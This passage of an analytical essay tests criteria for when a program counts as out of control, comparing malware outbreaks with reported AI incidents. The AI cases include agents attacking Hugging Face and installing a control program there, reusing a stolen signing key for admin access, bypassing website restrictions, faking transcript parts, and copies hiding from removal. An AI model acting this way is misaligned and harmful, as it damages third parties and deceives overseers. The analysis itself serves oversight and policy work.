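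The persistence test is misleading for open-weight models unless it also requires unauthorised activity. If a developer withdrew such a model and asked people to delete it, many would keep their copies. The model would survive, but on computers whose owners wanted it. A useful test would count only copies running without the machine owner's permission, or on servers rented under a false identity or with stolen money.

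Concealment could also make it harder to tell whether a removal has worked. The abandoned copies of Conficker did not react when people began to clean up, so a fall in the sinkhole's count usually meant fewer infections. An AI system might move or go quiet once it detected an attempt to remove it, so a fall in the number of visible copies could mean either that the removal had worked or that the copies had changed their behaviour. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no tools for covering its tracks, so their experiment does not show how hard it would be to find a worm that tried to hide.

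Survival on rented servers would be more impressive than anything Conficker did. Many of Conficker's copies survived because the owners of old computers did nothing to remove them. A cloud company switches off a server when the payments stop, so an AI system's copy would need a steady supply of money to still be running a year later. If no person was providing the money, the AI system must have been earning or stealing it. Conficker's median decline of 37% a year would therefore be a poor baseline for AI copies on rented servers.

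### Kill switches, damage and attribution

The search for kill switches carries over to the program around an AI model but not to the model itself. Researchers could confirm what WannaCry's kill switch did by reading the worm's code, but they cannot read a model's weights in the same way. If some input would make the model stop, they might have to find it by trying different inputs, and they could never be sure they had tried enough. They can still read the surrounding program, where a developer would most likely put a stop date or a deletion command.

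WannaCry kept spreading when its check got no answer, whereas OpenAI's Control Room produces no output if it cannot get permission, so a breakdown stops the model. That design is much safer for anyone who wants to keep control, but September's failed shutdown is a good reason to have little confidence in a kill switch that nobody has used successfully.

Damage estimates can be applied to AI systems, with the same faults as before, because they never depended on how a program worked. They would also miss some clear cases of agents exceeding their instructions. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents used developers' access keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. No confidential federal records were stolen. The financial damage was presumably tiny, whereas a criminal in full command of an AI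 system could cause billions of dollars in damage.

Attribution tests are based on the assumption that a program's author is hiding and that finding the author will reveal who controlled the program. The developer of an AI model is usually known, but somebody else may have set it running. If a criminal downloads an open-weight model and builds a worm with it, "author" could refer to the criminal or to the company that trained the model. Identifying the company would not show whether anyone could still command the worm.

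Even the origin of an agent can be disputed. TechSpot reports that Transluce, an AI research group, linked OpenAI's agents to an attempt to break into a US Education Department website. As of late September, OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. As with NotPetya, a question about the attack alone could resolve sooner than one that also covered who was behind it. Attribution would still help with removal, because investigators would know which company to ask to cut the agent off.

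### Did the program choose to continue?

People wrote every rule Conficker followed, so investigators didn't need to ask whether it wanted to survive. With an AI system, they may want to know whether the program itself or a person chose to keep it running. Malware investigators have no established test for this.

A similar comparison to the one between what an author wanted and what a worm did is possible for AI agents. Developers usually give agents written instructions, which are better evidence of what people intended than anything that survives for Stuxnet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the company's agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face". If the logs confirm this, the agents selected the target themselves. But people had told the agents to complete a test of their ability to attack computers and had reduced their safeguards, so the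 attack still depended on human decisions.

The California Attorney General objects to calling the models "rogue". The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is a strong argument about who is responsible, but it does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because the models could have selected Hugging Face without instructions and OpenAI could still be to blame for giving them the opportunity. Morris's conviction likewise did not depend on whether he intended the damage.

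A program can also keep running even if neither it nor anyone else chose this. The research model in September kept running because the automatic shutdown failed, and nothing in TechSpot's account suggests that the model resisted. Selection could have a similar effect on agents that copy their own files. If some copies happened to have instructions that made them harder to remove, more of those would survive and be copied again. After many rounds, most of the agents might be hard to remove, even if none had tried to be.

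Investigators could test whether an order to stop reached the system and it carried on regardless, which is a narrower question than whether it chose to. They could find the order in the logs and then put the same model in the same situation many times. If it stops in 98 of 100 repeats, then probably either the original failure was unusual or the order never properly reached the system. If it carries on in 60 of 100, the model tends to ignore such orders. This would not prove that it had a will of its own, but other researchers could repeat the test if they had access to the model.

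That would be a sensible way to investigate an incident, but it is better to leave choice out of most forecasting questions. "Did the AI decide to keep running?" has much the same problem as Metaculus' example about an AI's goals, because someone who knew everything the system had done could still be unsure of the answer. The tendency is more useful for predicting what will happen next. A system that regularly ignores orders to stop is more likely to resist removal than one whose shutdown mechanism happened to break.

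### What developers have to report

Nobody had a legal duty to declare that Conficker was out of control, but some AI developers now have to report certain incidents to a government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The second is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, with the same result. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

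This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

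New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Its definition of these incidents closely follows California's.

These definitions are much narrower than the everyday meaning of losing control. California's loss-of-control clause requires death or injury, and nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack would not qualify. It might qualify under the deception clause, but only if the models had deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to make them do so and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. Many of the 80 or more occasions that California cites in its lawsuit could fall outside the state's reporting law for the same reasons. A forecasting question that relied on reports made under that law could resolve "no" no matter how often agents escaped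 their test environments.

SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The small models that might spread across household devices are trained with far fewer, so an outbreak of them would probably not have to be reported. The law requires the developer to report, but the developer may not know about a copy of its open-weight model on someone else's server.

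The deadlines run from discovery, so they do not guarantee that the government hears of an incident soon after it happens. If the attack on Hugging Face had qualified and the deadlines had been counted from 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence, California's would have fallen on 4 August and a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July. OpenAI went public before either date. But TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian health statistics website in June and that the authorities there heard about it only in September.

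The public may not see the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so forecasters would often have to rely on what companies choose to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for such disclosures, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. EconoTimes reports that employees can propose incidents for publication and that an internal Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements.

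A single company may also use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older Preparedness Framework may define the term differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI could therefore treat an incident as a sign of catastrophic risk under its own policy without having to report it under the law. A question about whether a company will report a "catastrophic" AI incident needs to specify which definition applies.

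## Trying one set of criteria on past outbreaks and on AI

Combining the tests into a single question shows which of them decide the answer. Suppose a program counts as out of control if it meets four conditions:

1. Copies of it run on machines whose owners did not agree to it.
2. Two independent sources each count at least *N* of those copies.
3. At least *N* copies are still running *T* days after a public attempt to remove them began.
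4. No public evidence shows that anyone can stop them all.

These criteria are only an illustration, not an established standard. To begin with, *N* is 10,000 and *T* is 30 days.

In these criteria, two sources are "independent" if they come from different organisations that used different methods. A count of IP addresses can stand in for a count of machines only if it covers a day or less. "All" means all the copies that the sources counted, since nobody could prove that they can reach every copy, including any on unplugged USB sticks.

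### Scoring the old outbreaks

Every outbreak in the table meets the first condition. Conficker and Mirai each have two rows because their verdicts depend on which copies are assessed.

| Case | Two counts of 10,000? | 10,000 left after 30 days? | No one able to stop them? | Out of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stuxnet | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
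| Conficker A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conficker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mirai, original botnet | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Mirai, all botnets together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| WannaCry, original version | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| PlugX, USB version | Unclear | Yes | No | No |

The Morris worm was too small, since even the usual high estimate is 6,000 machines. It also disappeared too quickly. GAO found that university experts had eradicated it at most sites within two days, and according to Spafford, network traffic was almost back to normal by 8 November. The worm does meet the fourth condition, because its code contained no way to stop it.

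Stuxnet's count is unclear because it depends on one company's data. Symantec identified about 100,000 infected computers behind some 40,000 external IP addresses. Either figure would exceed the threshold, but both came from the same servers. The 100,000 is also a running total, so it may include computers that people had already cleaned.

The start of the attempt to remove Stuxnet is also hard to date. Symantec's antivirus software began detecting the worm under its own name on 13 July 2010, and Microsoft patched the flaw it used to spread by USB stick on 2 August. Iran's infected machines dropped out of Symantec's data on 22 August, more than thirty days after the first date but less than thirty after the second. Stuxnet meets the fourth condition because its creators had lost their servers by then, and no one is known to have had another way to stop the copies.

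Conficker A and B easily meet the conditions, but only for the period when defenders were blocking the worm's domain names. A sinkhole and a network telescope each recorded more than a million addresses on one day in January 2009, and millions of machines remained infected long after Microsoft released its removal tool that month. Asghari and colleagues note that the security company ESET still ranked Conficker sixth among the world's botnets in June 2014. Version C was also large and persistent, but it fails the fourth condition because its creators could still update it.

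Mirai was a single botnet until its source code was released, and two very different sources indicate that it had far more than 10,000 devices. Antonakakis and colleagues detected at least 200,000 infections with their network telescope in September 2016. Google, which was protecting Brian Krebs's website, logged 158,800 addresses during one minute of an attack on 25 September. Few devices change address within a minute, so this count should include few duplicates. It is unclear how many of the original botnet's devices survived a removal attempt, because other people's botnets were soon competing for them. The original botnet fails the fourth condition because its operators could have switched off the loader and let restarts clear the devices.

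Taken together, the Mirai botnets do meet the criteria. Somebody was running each botnet, but no operator could stop the others' botnets. Dyn logged 107,500 addresses in the October attack, and about 76,000 of them were also scanning with Mirai's signature. Some 100,000 devices were still infected three months after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. Akamai, an internet services company, disguised a program as an infected device, and it received 64,000 attack commands from Mirai servers in five months.

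WannaCry's best-known totals seem to come from one sinkhole and cover more than a day. Connections to that sinkhole continued for years, but they do not show that copies were still running, because a copy of the original version quit once it connected. The original version fails the fourth condition because registering one address stopped the copies that the sinkhole counted. No one could stop the altered versions that ignored the address, but it would be unclear whether they meet the criteria, because Sophos counted the attacks it blocked rather than the machines infected.

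At least 90,000 IP addresses contacted the PlugX server each day. The official removals relied on the same server, so they do not provide an independent count. They also reached only about 6% of that number, so tens of thousands of copies almost certainly remained. PlugX fails the fourth condition because Sekoia found that one reply from the server could make a copy delete itself. If "all" in that condition included copies on isolated computers and unplugged USB sticks, PlugX would meet it and the overall verdict on PlugX would become unclear.

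### Changing the numbers

Lowering *N* to 1,000 does not change any verdict. The Morris worm would then meet the second condition, if estimates can stand in for counts, but it would still fail the third because it is very unlikely that 1,000 copies were running in early December.

Restoring *N* to 10,000 and lowering *T* to seven days doesn't change any verdicts either. Stuxnet's survival becomes easier to judge, because a seven-day period from either starting date ends before the Iranian machines dropped out of the data, but its count still depends on Symantec. The Morris worm would probably fail even with both numbers lowered.

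The wording of the third condition matters more. If it required only one surviving copy, the Morris worm would pass with *N* at 1,000 and *T* at seven days, because network monitors recorded infection attempts for about a month. With *T* at 30 days, the result could depend on a day or two. Thirty days from Berkeley's first fix ended on 3 December, and Spafford dates the last recorded attempt only to early December.

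Famous outbreaks are a poor test of thresholds because most are famous for being large. Conficker infected more than a hundred times the threshold of 10,000 machines, so no reasonable value of *N* would have excluded it. Smaller outbreaks would be a more sensitive test. Matt Suiche estimated that he stopped the second version of WannaCry on about 10,000 machines, so a slightly different estimate could change whether that version met the second condition.

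### Dropping the last condition

Without the fourth condition, Conficker C changes from "no" to "yes". In April 2009 more than a million addresses infected with version C contacted the sinkholes, and Kaspersky found 200,652 in version C's peer-to-peer network. At least 300,000 were left in December. But in April its creators had used the peer-to-peer network to install new software on machines with version C, so the botnet would have counted as out of control under the criteria while its creators were using it to make money.

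Kimwolf would probably pass too, if a takedown counted as an attempt at removal. Its operators had been through several takedowns by December 2025, but KrebsOnSecurity still put it at more than two million devices in January, and those devices accepted only orders signed by the operators. GameoverZeus is another candidate, since Asghari and colleagues describe the attempt to sinkhole it as "more a tug of war" than a definitive takedown.

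The original Mirai botnet, WannaCry and PlugX would change from "no" to "unclear". For Mirai, the only missing evidence would be a count of the devices still in that botnet a month after internet providers began cleaning up.

Botnets like these can survive a removal attempt because their operators reinfect cleaned devices, change servers and fix whatever weaknesses the defenders exploited. A botnet can therefore meet the third condition through good management as well as through loss of control, and only the fourth condition distinguishes the two.

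### OpenAI's agents and a laboratory worm

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, ABC News published an Associated Press report titled *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). A question that relied on headlines could have resolved "yes" that day. Under the four conditions, the answer is "no" for every part of the incident.

If we treat the AI model as the program, the incident does not meet the first condition, because no copy is known to have run outside OpenAI's computers. The agents did install a small control program on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, this program checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results. Hugging Face had not agreed to run the control program, so it meets the first condition. But it ran on only 41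 servers, far too few to meet the second.

Counting agents gives larger numbers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. With *N* at 1,000, only the first figure would be high enough. The incident would fail the first condition anyway, because the agents' models were on OpenAI's own machines.

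The result for the third condition is less obvious. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 and 20 July and shut down the last known version of the research model on 29 July. One version therefore outlasted a seven-day limit, but not a 30-day one.

Counting surviving copies can also miss access that remains after the copies are gone. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a shared file store. They used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal software server. Stopping all the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

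The incident fails the fourth condition because OpenAI stopped the models, but the public cannot judge whether it found every copy. METR focused on events up to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's cleanup. The records may also be imperfect. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use.

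A company's own announcement is not neutral evidence either. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell quoted by ABC News, pointed out that stories about dangerous models can help OpenAI raise money, because investors take danger as a sign that a model is powerful. A developer may therefore have reasons to exaggerate a loss of control as well as to hide one.

The answer is also no for the worm that Guan and colleagues built. It fails the first condition because the researchers ran the machines themselves, and the second because the main test network had only 33 machines. It fails the fourth because they could shut the whole network down. They had also put four layers of containment outside the worm's reach, including a check designed to keep it from accidentally running elsewhere.

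The published experiment did not test the third condition, because its simulated network had no defenders trying to remove the worm. Guan and colleagues argue that surviving copies could reinfect cleaned machines. This is plausible, since copies often succeeded after earlier attempts had failed, and researchers could test it by adding a defender to the network. But even a worm that defeated every defender would get a "no" while it stayed in the laboratory, because the criteria only identify escapes that have already happened and do not measure how close one is.

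### A famous failure and a botnet that passes

The Morris worm does not meet the criteria, which is awkward because its author plainly could not stop it. One fix would be to set *N* at 10,000 machines or 1% of the computers on the internet, whichever is smaller. In 1988 that would have been about 600 machines. But this rule requires an estimate of the internet's size, and the worm would probably still fail the third condition because administrators removed it so quickly.

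Requiring only one surviving copy would solve that problem, but then almost any old worm that had once spread widely enough and that nobody could stop would meet the criteria. Peter Kleissner, for instance, was still finding machines infected with Stuxnet years after its discovery.

A better change would be to waive the third condition if researchers show that the code gave its creators no way to stop it. The Morris worm would then meet the criteria with the lower *N*. The drawback is that a worm could count as out of control even if administrators removed every copy in a weekend, which is much less frightening than what most people would understand by the term.

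The criteria can also make the opposite error and give a "yes" for a botnet that somebody controls, as they do when Mirai's botnets are counted together. Applying them to each operator's botnet separately would avoid this, but someone would have to work out who runs each botnet. The 33 groups of Mirai servers that Antonakakis and colleagues identified may not correspond to 33 operators. Separate verdicts would also hide the fact that Mirai's creators could not stop strangers from using their code.

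A secretive operator can cause the same error, because the fourth condition treats a lack of evidence as a lack of control. In 2022 Mozi's creators had been arrested and devices were still infected, so it might have met the criteria if two sources had counted those devices and someone had tried to remove the malware. But a signed update shut Mozi down in August 2023, so somebody probably could have stopped it all along.

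The fourth condition could instead require positive evidence, either that the copies had no working way to receive a stop order or that their creators had publicly tried and failed to stop them. Mozi would not have met this version of the condition. Conficker A and B would meet it, but only because researchers had analyzed the worm's code and defenders had blocked its domain names every day. An equally uncontrollable worm that attracted less attention would not meet it.

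That drawback should be smaller for an AI system whose developer is known, because the developer can try to stop it and publish the result. It remains large for a worm that someone in hiding builds on an open-weight model.
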